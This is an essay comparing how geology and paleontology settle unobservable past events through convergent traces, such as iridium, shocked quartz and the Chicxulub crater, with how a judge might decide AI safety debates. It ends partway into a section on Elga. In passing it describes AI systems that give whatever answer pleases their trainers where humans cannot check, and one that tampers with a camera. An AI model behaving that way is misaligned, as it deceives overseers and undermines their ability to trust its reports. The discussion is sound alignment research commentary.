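# Convergent traces in the historical sciences as a model for judging claims about unobservable facts

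## Facts that exist but that no judge can check

The historical sciences, which include geology, paleontology, archaeology and parts of biology and astronomy, reconstruct particular past events from the effects those events left behind. Geologists treat it as an established fact that a large asteroid hit the Earth at the end of the dinosaurs' time, although nobody saw the collision and nobody can repeat it. In AI debate, a much younger idea from AI safety research, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, usually a person, decides between them. Researchers hope the judge will reach the right answer even when the question is far too hard for the judge alone. In both cases someone has to settle a matter of fact they cannot observe, and the historical sciences have had much longer to find out when that is possible.

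### Missing answers and hidden answers

Some questions, perhaps including whether loyalty matters more than candour, may have no answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes debates on subjective questions of this sort, where neither the judge nor the debaters have a ground truth to appeal to. Without one, nobody can compute how often the judge is right.

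Other questions have a definite answer that nobody can check. Either it rained on the spot where Paris now stands on a given day ten thousand years ago or it did not, but nobody can go back and look.

A judge may be unable to check even a fact about the present. In *Inaccessible Information* (2020), Paul Christiano imagines an AI model that predicts what Alice will say next. The model may predict well because it has built a detailed representation of her thoughts. Its makers can check each prediction against what Alice then says, but they can't check an answer to "What is Alice thinking?" this way, even though the model may contain a good one.

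Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), calls information of this second kind inaccessible. On his definition, information is accessible only if people can check it directly, given other accessible information, or if a model can learn to report it through transfer. Transfer means that a model that learns to answer checkable questions correctly may go on giving correct answers to neighbouring ones, as when a model that forecasts the next day can also forecast the next month. Christiano thinks transfer is "kind of dicey", and doubts that it would ever make a model describe Alice's thoughts in words people can understand. He lists pairs of questions to show how ordinary the gap between accessible and inaccessible information is. "What's on my financial statement?" is accessible, but "How much money do I really have?" may not be. The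 pair that matters most for debate is "Is this argument convincing?" and "Is this argument correct?"

There can still be evidence about inaccessible facts. What Alice would say under various conditions is evidence about what she is thinking, and Christiano himself compares the situation to scientific theory, where physicists infer electrons from the behaviour of things they can see.

### The debate game

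Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot evaluate directly. The game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
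5. One side's win is the other side's loss, and each debater maximizes its own chance of winning.

Training repeats this process many times, and the debaters learn to do whatever wins. After training, the debate is optional, because a debater that expects a challenge should already give its best answer at step 2.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question, but their example of counting prime numbers shows why one might believe it. Suppose a debater, here called Alice, gives a false figure for the number of primes below one billion. The judge cannot count them, but the rules require Alice to also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is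 also wrong, and Bob, the other debater, says which. Alice must then split that half. After about thirty splits, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. Before that, the judge needs only addition and subtraction. If Alice's figures had been true, Bob would have had no false half to identify.

Bob only has to trace the lie to a checkable fact, meaning a statement in the debate that the judge can confirm without trusting either debater. He never has to teach the judge the true total.

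Later theory has kept this structure. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best one whatever the opponent does, for problems that can be broken into sub-claims without small errors among them overturning the conclusion. Yet each run of the procedure ends with a person directly evaluating one last sub-claim. The paper models that person as an oracle, a black box that returns a verdict on any question, and notes that all earlier theoretical work on debate did the same. The guarantee is strong, but it assumes that the person's verdict on the last sub-claim is reliable, so it doesn't help when that sub-claim is "Alice is thinking of her sister", which no judge can check.

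The founding claim can be restated as an honest advantage, meaning that the honest debater is more likely to win when both debaters are equally able and each argues as well as it can. They must be equally able because a skilled honest debater who beats a clumsy liar has shown only that skill wins. In principle, any chance of winning above one half is enough for training, since a debater that maximizes its wins will then prefer honesty. In practice, researchers have wanted a larger advantage. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues argued in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, an account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, that honest strategies need "a fundamental, systematic advantage", and they aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

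### A coin nobody reveals

The argument that honesty has an advantage in debate depends on a fact the judge can check. Debating whether a coin came up heads is useless, for example, if nobody ever reveals the coin. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this dependence when they discuss questions too large to show to a judge, such as one about an enormous photograph. They let the debaters reveal small pieces of the photograph, and add that debate only works if the revealed pieces cannot be lies.

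The judge cannot tell from the debate how the coin fell. Both debaters know it landed heads, but the liar says tails. The honest debater can describe the glint of light on the monarch's face, and the liar can describe the coat of arms just as well. Each side can match any argument the other makes, so refuting the lie is no easier than telling it. The judge can only guess, and each side wins half the time.

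Most disputes are less bare than this. Even so, Irving and colleagues list reasons to doubt that honesty is the best policy with real judges and complex questions. One of them bears directly on circumstantial evidence. Many judgments require someone to put several lines of evidence together, while a debate follows a single line down to its end. One debater can summarize the whole body of evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary, and this works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition. Whether it works in general, they say, is unclear. (A separate difficulty, the long argument with an error that neither side can locate, arises even when every step is checkable.)

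Christiano's deeper doubt is that rewarding a model for correct answers where people can check, and for plausible and consistent answers where they cannot, gives no reason to expect an honest model. One model that does well under this scheme reports what it believes. Another, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy, gives whatever answer it expects will most please the person training it. Where people can check, the most pleasing answer is the true one, so the two models agree. Where people cannot check, the instrumental policy scores at least as well as the honest model, and may score better if the truth happens to look slightly wrong.

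Christiano concluded that debate was not very likely to be enough on its own, and neither was amplification, a related method in which a person answers a hard question by combining an AI system's answers to easier ones. He expected that sooner or later there would be knowledge that such a process never brings out. He explained this only for amplification, but the reasoning extends easily to debate. A debater is rewarded for convincing the judge, which can be checked, rather than for being correct. An opponent can expose a convincing but false argument only by pointing to something the judge can assess, and some knowledge gives neither side much to point to. For example, a person who senses that a piece of software will be hard to maintain may have no better justification than that such hunches have usually been right. Christiano did not regard this as a special defect of debate, since he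 knew of no approach that made real progress on the problem.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a later report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), gives a physical version of this problem. An AI system chooses actions that make the scene look good on camera, and some of those actions work by tampering with the camera. The footage does not show the tampering, but the model that predicts the footage has information about it.

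Experiments so far are consistent with the idea that how well debate works depends on what information reaches the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the disputed passage.

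### Sciences that work under a similar handicap

If the coin in the earlier example had landed in wet paint before someone pocketed it, the judge still could not see the coin but could look at the paint. A liar would then have to explain the coat of arms pressed into it. The imprint is a trace, meaning a present effect of a past or hidden event that can serve as evidence of that event.

Historical scientists work almost entirely with facts that no judge can check. In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, the philosopher Carol Cleland (2002) describes the typical investigation as starting from puzzling traces of long-past events, which the investigator explains by proposing a common cause. Investigators cannot rerun the event in a laboratory because, according to Cleland (2001) in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific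 method*, the time frame is too long and the conditions are too complex.

Some scientists have thought this disqualifying. Cleland's main example is Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, who wrote in his book *In Search of Deep Time* (1999) that "they can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific", and a few pages later that "No science can ever be historical." Cleland reads "they" as all hypotheses about the remote past, but in the longer passage that Hays (2007) transcribes in *Evolutionary mirror-reading*, Gee is attacking stories of human evolution as steady improvement, in which advances in posture, brain and hand drive one another. Campbell (2001), in a review of the book, likewise takes its main target to be the habit of arranging fossils into lines of ancestors and descendants. Gee's remedy was cladistics, which groups organisms by shared characteristics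 without claiming which was the ancestor of which. He therefore did not think fossils useless, though his second statement is as sweeping as Cleland says.

Cleland answers that historical scientists do test their hypotheses, by looking for traces that distinguish between rivals. But the narrower complaint is still worth keeping, because a debate judge faces the same danger. According to Campbell, Gee objected that the ancestor stories cannot be tested and so rest on the authority of whoever tells them. A judge who picks the more fluent of two debaters about an unseen coin is also relying on the speaker's authority. Campbell compares the resemblances between fossils to circumstantial evidence in a criminal case, which can mislead badly but is sometimes the only evidence available.

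### How much one trace is worth

Some traces are better evidence than others, and the standard measure of the difference is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the trace under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (Sober and Steel, 2013) gives the example of a system that is always in one of two states, 0 or 1. If the system was in state 0 in the past, the probability that it is in state 0 now is 0.96. If it was in state 1, that probability is 0.02. Observing state 0 today therefore favours a past state of 0 over a past state of 1 by a ratio of 0.96 to 0.02, or 48 to 1.

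The likelihood ratio answers that question. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true:

0.96 / 0.02 = 48

A ratio above 1 means the evidence favours the first hypothesis, a principle the philosopher Ian Hacking named the Law of Likelihood. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither. The statistician Richard Royall suggested 8 as a reasonable line between weak and strong evidence, and 48 is far above it.

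It is tempting to conclude that the system was probably in state 0. Sober and Steel warn that this does not follow. The ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the evidence. How probable a hypothesis is afterwards depends also on its prior probability, which is how probable it was before the evidence came in. Bayes' theorem joins the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

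If the two past states were equally probable beforehand, the observation moves the odds of state 0 from 1:1 to 48:1, a probability of about 98%. If state 0 had only one chance in a thousand, the odds move from 1:999 to 48:999, and its probability is still under 5%. If its prior probability was one in 49, the same observation makes the two states equally probable. Strong evidence for a very improbable hypothesis can therefore leave it improbable, as can happen when someone tests positive for a rare disease.

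A second caution is that the example stipulates the figures 0.96 and 0.02. For a real trace, we can estimate such figures only if we know the process connecting the past to the present well enough, and Sober and Steel tell readers not to forget that "if".

The ratio also explains the problem with the unrevealed coin. A debater assigned to argue for heads will say "heads" however the coin fell. The statement is equally probable on both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the judge's odds don't change. The imprint in the paint does change the odds, because a coat of arms is far more probable there if the coin fell one way than if it fell the other.

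The historical sciences have worked examples of hidden facts that traces settled, and of others that traces left open. These can suggest, by analogy, when circumstantial evidence about a hidden fact is strong enough to give the honest debater a real advantage. The analogy is weak in two places. Layers of clay aren't formed to mislead geologists, but one of the two debaters wins only if the judge gets it wrong. A geologist can also dig somewhere else, while the judge may see only what the debaters choose to show.

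## How traces and smoking guns settle what happened in the past

Cleland divides testing a hypothesis about the past into two stages. Scientists first think up several rival explanations for a puzzling set of traces, then look for a further trace that one rival explains better than the others. Scientists informally call such a trace a smoking gun, and Cleland gave the phrase a technical meaning.

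### Rival explanations and the trace that separates them

The traces are puzzling because nobody would expect to find them together. Each rival hypothesis explains why they occur together by proposing a common cause, a single event that produced them. The rivals must exclude one another, so at most one of them is right.

An experimenter testing whether copper expands when heated can heat one piece after another and change whatever else might be affecting the result. A geologist has no such control over an asteroid impact. If there is a smoking gun, it already exists somewhere, and the geologist has to find it and recognise it.

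In 2002 Cleland defined a smoking gun as a trace, or group of traces, that "unambiguously discriminates one hypothesis from among a set of currently available hypotheses" as the best explanation of what investigators have found so far. Her first example is continental drift. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had moved apart, which explained why the Atlantic coasts of Africa and South America fit together and why rocks and fossils on the two sides match. The rival theory, that the crust only moves up and down as the Earth cools and shrinks, explained the matching coasts less well, but nobody knew of anything that could move a continent sideways. In 1960 the geologist Harry Hess suggested that the sea floor spreads. The smoking gun for his idea was a pattern of magnetic stripes in the ocean floor, symmetrical on either side of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. Most scientists still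 held back for a few more years, until the theory of plate tectonics supplied a mechanism. Cleland concludes that a successful historical hypothesis has to explain many different traces at once, through a process that could physically have produced them.

In *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun*, Cleland (2013) calls a smoking gun "a capstone piece of evidence", which investigators can recognise only alongside their other evidence, although the phrase suggests something that convicts by itself. Few traces would point clearly to one hypothesis if found alone. Cleland also allows that a smoking gun may support more than one hypothesis, as long as it makes those better explanations than the rest.

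A trace also counts as a smoking gun only relative to the hypotheses being compared. It can show that an impact explains the evidence better than volcanoes do, but not that an impact explains it better than a hypothesis nobody has thought of. Cleland (2011) points out in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* that the correct hypothesis may never occur to anyone, and that a trace can stop counting as a smoking gun after a later discovery. This limit is more restrictive in AI debate, where the judge normally compares just two answers. If both are wrong, even the best possible trace can only show which one fits better.

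Some proposed smoking guns fail to settle the question. ALH84001, a Martian meteorite discovered in Antarctica in 1984, contains tiny magnetite crystals just like those made by some bacteria on Earth. When Cleland wrote in 2002, no known non-living process could produce crystals of that shape and purity. The NASA team that proposed ancient microbes as the explanation called the crystals a smoking gun. Most scientists were not persuaded. They thought an unknown chemical process might make such crystals, and intensive study of the rock had found no second trace that was equally hard to explain without life.

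### Why past events leave so much behind

All this assumes that when unlikely things turn up together, a shared origin is more likely than coincidence. If two students hand in essays with the same eleven spelling mistakes, their teacher will suspect that one copied from the other or that both copied from a third. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach formalized this reasoning as the principle of the common cause. He held that such coincidences must have a common cause unless one of the events caused the other. Cleland thinks this is too strong, because some puzzling coincidences do have separate causes. She claims only that a common cause is the best explanation of seemingly improbable coincidences. She adds that any collection of traces has some common cause, even if it is only the big bang, so the informative one is usually the most recent.

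Elliott Sober, among others, doubts the principle and sees it as either a rule of method or a piece of metaphysics. Cleland defends it by arguing that it rests on a physical fact, an asymmetry in time that the philosopher David Lewis described. She explains the asymmetry using the example of a broken window.

When a baseball goes through a bedroom window, it leaves a ball on the floor and glass on both sides of an empty frame. One event, the ball hitting the pane, explains all of it. Working out what happened doesn't require every piece of glass, since many different handfuls of well-scattered fragments would be enough. In reverse, dozens of separate pieces would have to leap into the air at the same moment and fit themselves into a seamless pane just as the ball flew out. Nobody ever sees this happen, because it would take many independent events, all perfectly coordinated.

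Events leave many separate effects, and many different sets of those effects are each sufficient, given the laws of nature, to show that the event happened. But few events have many separate prior causes that are each sufficient to produce them. Lewis called this difference the asymmetry of overdetermination. A short circuit isn't enough to start a house fire, for example, because the fire also needs something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. Exceptions, such as a firing squad whose bullets all reach the heart together, are rare.

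The same asymmetry makes the perfect crime difficult. A gunman can easily prevent a shooting by not pulling the trigger. Once he has fired, he has to deal with each footprint, each fingerprint, flakes of skin, disturbed dust and the light already travelling away from the scene. He has to remove these traces separately, because removing one leaves the others in place.

Cleland traces the asymmetry to two well-established pieces of physics. One is the second law of thermodynamics, the tendency of physical systems to become more disordered. The ash from an eruption never returns to the volcano and rebuilds the mountain. The other is that waves spread outwards from their source. When a stone drops into a still pond, a short stretch of ripple is enough to work out where it fell, but removing every sign of the splash would require intervening all over the surface. Most causes therefore have many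 later effects, so a person who finds several of them can infer the common cause. If each cause had only one effect, or if most events happened by chance, nobody could make this inference.

The thesis requires only that the traces exist, and they may be too small, too scattered or too complicated for anyone to read. Cleland also allows that a small set of traces may only make the event much more likely, without proving it. Critics dispute how well the asymmetry survives millions of years of erosion and decay. But if it holds even roughly, a debate about a physical event should rarely be as hopeless as the one about the unrevealed coin, because a real coin makes a sound when it lands and someone usually hears it.

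### Iridium, quartz and a crater

Cleland's main case is the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which killed about three quarters of all species, including every dinosaur except the birds. Before 1980, paleontologists took at least six explanations seriously: a pandemic, climate change, volcanoes, a nearby exploding star, an asteroid or comet impact, and "evolutionary senescence", the idea that a group of organisms grows old and dies out. No evidence strongly favoured any of them, and many paleontologists suspected that nobody would ever know the cause.

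A thin layer of clay, often between two beds of limestone, marks the end of the Cretaceous in rocks around the world. Walter Alvarez, a geologist, wanted to know how long this layer had taken to form. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a rare metal that reaches the Earth in meteorite dust at a steady rate, so the amount in the clay would indicate how long the layer took to build up. They expected very little but found about 10 parts per billion, some thirty times the background of about 0.3. *Unraveling the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary event across the Gulf of Mexico* recounts that the first sites were in Italy, Denmark and New Zealand. Geologists later found excess iridium in the layer around the world, and at some North American sites it reached a thousand times the background.

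The Earth's crust contains little iridium because most of it sank toward the centre with the iron while the planet was forming. Many asteroids and comets still have plenty. The Alvarezes thought an impact had killed the dinosaurs, but volcanologists pointed out that the Earth's mantle is also rich in iridium and that eruptions bring mantle material to the surface. The Deccan Traps, an enormous region of lava flows in India, were an obvious candidate because they had formed at about the time the dinosaurs died out.

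The iridium therefore left researchers with two main explanations, impact and volcanism. It did not refute the others, since a plague could still have killed the dinosaurs shortly before or after an asteroid struck. But the pandemic hypothesis did not explain the iridium, and Cleland observes that researchers simply stopped discussing it. The iridium did little to decide between impact and volcanism, because both were plausible sources of the metal.

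In 1984 Bruce Bohor and colleagues reported quartz grains in the clay with intersecting sets of parallel fractures. Only enormous pressure breaks quartz like this, and geologists knew of such grains only from meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Defenders of volcanism suggested that violent eruptions might also produce them, but fieldwork over the next few years failed to support this. Other field studies undercut the idea that eruptions could spread so much iridium around the globe.

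According to Cleland, the iridium and the quartz together convinced most geologists that something huge had hit the Earth. The quartz is an example of what she calls a capstone. It has no direct bearing on the pandemic hypothesis, but it was decisive because the iridium had already ruled out all but two explanations, and only one of those could account for shattered grains.

Researchers then found more traces, as Lewis's thesis would lead one to expect. The clay contains glassy droplets, apparently of rock that the impact melted and threw into the air, and soot and ash at tens of thousands of times the normal level. It also contains fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules) with gases from space trapped inside. In 2002 Cleland argued that these traces would have established the impact even if the clay had contained no iridium.

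Her supporting example has since become less convincing. She noted that more and more scientists attributed the much older Permian extinction to an asteroid as well, largely because of fullerenes in rocks that lacked the iridium. The geology blog post *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction* (2026) reports that researchers have linked the Permian extinction more convincingly to volcanic activity, in which magma baked thick sediments and released a surge of gas. Fullerenes fitted well with the other evidence in the Cretaceous case, but they did much less to settle the Permian one because there was no iridium or shocked quartz to support them.

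In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified a buried structure at Chicxulub, on the coast of Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, as a crater of the right size and age. Cleland disagrees with accounts that treat this as the turning point. A crater is a local feature, and it is difficult to connect one in Mexico with deaths in New Zealand, whereas the iridium and quartz lie in a layer that covers the planet. She thinks that if geologists had found the crater first, few would have seen it as compelling evidence about the extinction.

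The measurements have changed since Cleland's 2002 paper, which put the crater at 200 to 300 kilometres across and about 65 million years old. Williams (2026), in *Researchers Narrow Down the Type of Meteorite that Killed the Dinosaurs*, gives a width of 180 kilometres and an impactor 10 to 15 kilometres in diameter. The current estimate of the crater's age is about 66.05 million years.

### Showing that the impact caused the extinction

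Evidence that an asteroid hit the Earth does not by itself show that the impact killed the dinosaurs. The iridium and the quartz would look the same if the last dinosaur had died a hundred thousand years earlier. Many paleontologists accepted the impact but still doubted that it explained the extinction.

They had good reason. If the impact was responsible, species must have died out all over the world and almost at once. The fossil record was too coarse to show this, since it could not distinguish deaths within a few years of each other from deaths spread over 10,000 years, or perhaps even 500,000. Some fossils suggested that the extinctions were well under way before the impact, in which case it at most finished off groups that were already disappearing.

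The paleontologist Peter Ward looked for better evidence in ammonites, coiled-shelled sea animals that left far more fossils than the dinosaurs did. In the sea cliffs of northern Spain, the highest ammonite he could find lay 10 metres below the clay, which suggested that the animals had died out tens of thousands of years before the clay formed. He then moved a short way up the coast to France, where he found abundant ammonites within a metre of the clay and none above it. Apparently some local crisis had wiped them out in Spain while they continued to thrive nearby.

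Plants provided the evidence from land. Pollen from flowering plants is abundant up to the bottom of the clay and then vanishes, and above the clay there are masses of fern spores. Ferns are among the first plants to colonise devastated ground, as botanists saw after Mount St Helens erupted. The pollen and spores therefore suggest that something quickly cleared the ground around the time the clay began to form, and that ferns then spread across it.

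These studies, along with others on plankton, won over most paleontologists. Cleland takes this to show that a smoking gun can be a large and varied body of evidence, which stretches the term considerably. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, argues that much research on fossils involves no smoking gun. His example is the "Lilliput effect", the tendency of animals to be smaller after a mass extinction than before it. No single fossil could establish the effect, because it is a pattern across a vast number of them, and Turner says that calling such a pattern a smoking gun would stretch the notion "beyond recognition". The claim that the impact caused the extinction depends heavily on patterns of this kind. Ward's striking find at the French cliff mattered because fossils of other organisms, on other continents, stopped at the same level.

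### New traces and a continuing dispute

Early researchers could measure how much iridium the end-Cretaceous boundary layer contained, but a large amount of iridium can come from more than one source. Isotopes, which are versions of an element that differ in mass, can help identify the source. In *Ruthenium isotopes show the Chicxulub impactor was a carbonaceous-type asteroid*, Fischer-Gödde, Tusch and colleagues (2024) measured isotopes of ruthenium, a metal from the same chemical group as iridium. They compared samples from three sites at the boundary with samples from five other impacts, between 36 and 470 million years old, and from much older impact layers. The boundary samples matched carbonaceous asteroids, which formed beyond the orbit of Jupiter. Samples from the five other impacts more closely resembled stony asteroids from nearer the Sun.

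*Impact events*, a summary of the study, adds that the ruthenium was uniform across the boundary samples and did not match the Earth's. Metal from the mantle should look terrestrial, so the ruthenium distinguishes impact from volcanism as the source of the metals, without relying on the quartz. This is a good example of overdetermination, because a quite different trace gives the same answer forty years after the quartz appeared to settle the matter.

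Williams reports that in July 2026 a team used nickel isotope measurements to narrow down the asteroid's type further, to CO chondrites, a rare class of meteorite that contains unusually little sulphur.

Researchers agree much less about the Deccan Traps. They dispute whether the eruptions caused some or most of the deaths, though hardly anyone now offers the eruptions as an alternative to the impact. *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event* describes the impact and the eruptions as "fiercely contested" triggers, but notes that precise dating puts the impact and the extinction at the same time. Ying, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*, see "overwhelming evidence" that the impact triggered the marine extinction.

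Part of the dispute is about when the lava erupted. Two teams that published new dates in 2019 agreed that the eruptions began about 400,000 years before the impact and ended about 600,000 years after the end of the Cretaceous, with at least half the lava appearing after the impact (National Geographic, 2019). One of the teams, Sprain, Renne and colleagues, estimated in *The eruptive tempo of Deccan volcanism in relation to the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* that about 75% appeared after the impact. But in November 2025, Vivek Kale and coworkers recalculated the volumes from more than 80 sections of lava and estimated that about 70% erupted in the 300,000 years before the extinction. They think the eruptions had badly weakened life on Earth by the time the asteroid arrived.

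*Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction* objects that Kale and coworkers did not analyse the fossils from those 300,000 years. Other researchers have, and they found no rise in extinctions among plankton, ammonites, clams or snails when the volcanoes were most active. The oceans cooled during the last 150,000 years of the Cretaceous. Dinosaur fossils in Montana and North Dakota continue to within a few tens of centimetres of the boundary, in numbers comparable to those lower down.

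If Kale and coworkers are right about the lava, this objection becomes stronger, because the more lava erupted before the impact, the more volcanic damage species had already lived through.

In the same period, some plankton became dwarfed and some mammals declined. *Paleoenvironmental implications of Deccan volcanism* (2025) describes an unstable climate and increasing chemical weathering, probably made worse by acid rain, as the eruptions peaked. These are signs of stress rather than extinction, and the volcanic effects look small beside those of the impact. A conference abstract, *Short- and Long-term carbon cycle and climate responses* (2025), puts the warming from the first eruptions at about 2°C and the cooling from the impact at 10°C or more. Another abstract, *Using Quantitative Paleosecular Variation Analysis to Refine the Tempo of Deccan Eruptions* (2025), finds that eruptions in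 one part of the sequence came roughly 3,000 years apart. Sulphur from one eruption would have left the air long before the next, so its cooling could not build up.

The eruptions might eventually have caused a mass extinction by themselves. The blog post concedes that this is hard to test, because the asteroid struck before the eruptions' full effects could be seen. A mass extinction caused by these eruptions alone never happened, so it left no traces.

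Researchers also disagree about how the impact killed. For years many blamed sulphur, which forms a haze that blocks sunlight. Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, give it a smaller role. The low-sulphur meteorite also suggests a smaller role, although the rock at Chicxulub contained sulphur too. Philippe Claeys, who worked on the nickel study, thinks fine debris was the main factor. Debris could have killed by causing cold or darkness. Riddle (2026), in *Heat-trapping asteroid dust may have incinerated the dinosaurs within hours*, says it could also have killed by trapping heat in the atmosphere just after the impact.

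Ying and colleagues tried to separate some of these possibilities with a computer model of ocean plankton. They simulated a hundred years with the reduced sunlight, extra carbon dioxide and added nutrients that an impact would have produced. The sea surface cooled from 26.4°C to 12.3°C within three years, and 78% of the types of plankton died out. Then they changed one factor at a time. Reduced sunlight alone reproduced most of the losses, while the carbon dioxide had almost no effect. When they kept the light at its old level and let the water cool, most of the plankton survived outside the high latitudes, which suggests that darkness rather than cold caused most of the losses.

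This is the sort of mechanism that Wegener lacked, and it makes the impact a more credible cause of the extinction. It does not test the impact hypothesis against the volcanic one, because the researchers began by assuming an impact. Cleland's account leaves out this kind of evidence. Turner complains that she says nothing about modelling, in which scientists study an artificial system to learn about a real one.

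### What a missing crater would have shown

Cleland thinks the historical sciences fit poorly with a common textbook account of science, in which scientists make predictions and abandon hypotheses that fail them. The Alvarezes came across the iridium while trying to answer a different question, and had not predicted it. Even today, she argues, nobody could predict an iridium layer just from the claim that a large meteorite struck, because the meteorite might have been poor in iridium or later geological processes might have scattered the metal.

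Failed predictions also count for little. In a 1998 book, the geologist James Powell wrote that a huge crater had formed 65 million years ago and that "if it has not disappeared, it may yet be found". Before anyone had identified the crater, this version of the prediction would have been hard to test because, as Cleland points out, the condition undercuts it. Oceans cover about 70% of the planet, and the moving sea floor eventually carries an ocean crater down into the mantle. If geologists had searched for decades and found nothing, most would still have believed in the impact. Ward's failure in Spain likewise did not refute the claim that the impact killed the ammonites, because he had predicted only that somewhere on Earth there were rocks with ammonites just below the clay and none above it.

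Turner had earlier offered a counterexample, the "snowball Earth" hypothesis that ice covered the whole planet several times more than 550 million years ago. Some geologists expected such a freeze to stop rivers and weathering, leaving a gap in the sediments. Researchers who looked in Oman found layers of sediment instead. Turner took this as a rare case of a historical hypothesis that scientists rejected because its prediction failed. Cleland replies that scientists did not reject it but argued about whether the ice cover was complete, how long each freeze lasted and whether the expected gap followed from the hypothesis at all.

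In his 2013 reply, Turner proposes a broader definition of prediction, in which a hypothesis predicts a piece of evidence, relative to a rival, whenever the likelihood ratio between them is above 1. An iridium layer is clearly more probable after an asteroid impact than after a pandemic, so in this sense the impact hypothesis did predict the iridium. Cleland is right that historical scientists seldom make predictions in the narrower sense, in which a prediction has to follow from a hypothesis by strict logic.

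He also accuses Cleland of holding incompatible positions. Sometimes she says that nobody can predict an iridium layer from an impact, and sometimes that the prediction is possible but not risky, because the metal may since have dispersed. He argues, too, that vague predictions can be impressive. Many philosophers think evidence counts for more when nobody could have tailored the hypothesis to fit it, and those who proposed the impact didn't know about Ward's ammonites in France. Cleland answers that the fossils would have been just as significant if Ward had found them by accident.

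The likelihood ratio shows how both can be right about the crater. Suppose that an impact had a 30% chance of leaving a crater that geologists could find today, roughly the chance that it hit land. Suppose also that, if there was no impact, there was one chance in a thousand of finding an unrelated crater of the right size and age. These are illustrative figures. The ratios for impact over no impact are then:

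finding a crater: 0.30 / 0.001 = 300

finding no crater: 0.70 / 0.999 ≈ 0.70

A crater would favour the impact hypothesis by 300 to 1, while its absence would count against the hypothesis by only about 1.4 to 1. So the hypothesis predicts a crater in Turner's sense, but, as Cleland says, the absence of one would have barely weakened it. The same holds for any trace that rarely survives.

Their disagreement is therefore largely about a word, and Turner says that the rest of Cleland's account doesn't need her view of prediction. But Cleland has a more practical worry, that often nobody can estimate even roughly the chance of finding such a trace. How much a missing trace counts depends almost entirely on that chance. If a crater had a 99% chance of surviving, finding none would favour "no impact" by about 100 to 1. When a debater argues that an event cannot have happened because it would have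 left a record, the judge can give the argument very little weight without knowing how often such records last.

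## When the surviving traces do not settle the question

Cleland's confidence in the historical sciences depends on Lewis's asymmetry of overdetermination, the thesis that an event's effects are more than sufficient to show that it happened. Derek Turner objected, in a 2005 paper and a 2007 book, *Making Prehistory*, that the effects can be sufficient in this sense even when nobody can interpret them.

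He extended the example of the broken window. Suppose someone has swept up and left only a few shards of glass under the refrigerator. The exact state of every molecule in the house may still determine that a baseball came through the window. But a person who finds the shards learns only that something made of glass broke, and it could have been a jar.

### Processes that destroy evidence

Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, borrows Sober's example of a ball dropped from the rim of a bowl. The ball comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the rim it starts. We can still observe the ball, but its final position is equally probable for every starting point, so the likelihood ratio between any two starting points is 1.

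Fossilization destroys a great deal of information too. Only a tiny percentage of the members of any species end up as fossils, and those that do usually lose their soft parts. But history also preserves information, and Turner thinks that only research into particular processes can show how much. (Sober and Steel have proved theorems about how fast information disappears, but whether a given process meets their conditions is again a matter for research.)

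Turner calls the resulting problem local underdetermination. It arises when two hypotheses meet four conditions:

1. They are incompatible and are serious rivals.
2. All the evidence now available supports them equally well.
3. As far as anyone can tell, they are about equally good in other respects, such as simplicity and explanatory power.
4. Background theories give some reason to think that no later evidence will ever separate them.

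The word "local" sets these cases apart from general scepticism, such as the worry that God created the universe five minutes ago. That worry applies equally to every claim about the past and has little to do with how scientists work.

One of Turner's cases is *Caytonia*, an extinct seed plant from the time of the dinosaurs. Paleobotanists know it from detached pieces, including leaves and seed-bearing organs, and can't tell whether it was a shrub or a vine, because either could have shed the same pieces. What scientists know about how plants fossilize also gives them some reason to think the answer is lost, which meets the fourth condition and makes this more than an ordinary gap in knowledge.

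Turner concluded that it is harder to know about the distant past than about things too small to see. Physicists can manipulate electrons to produce new evidence, but paleontologists cannot do the same with dinosaurs. Theories about the past, unlike theories about electrons, also imply that much of the evidence is gone for good. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that there is a difference but suggests that Turner overstates it, since computer simulations can supply plausible information about past processes.

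### A fried egg with a false history

Turner's objection could be right even if Lewis's thesis is true. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001) that the thesis is false. He described a way for all the many traces of an event to come about without the event and without anything breaking the laws of nature, which Lewis had claimed was impossible.

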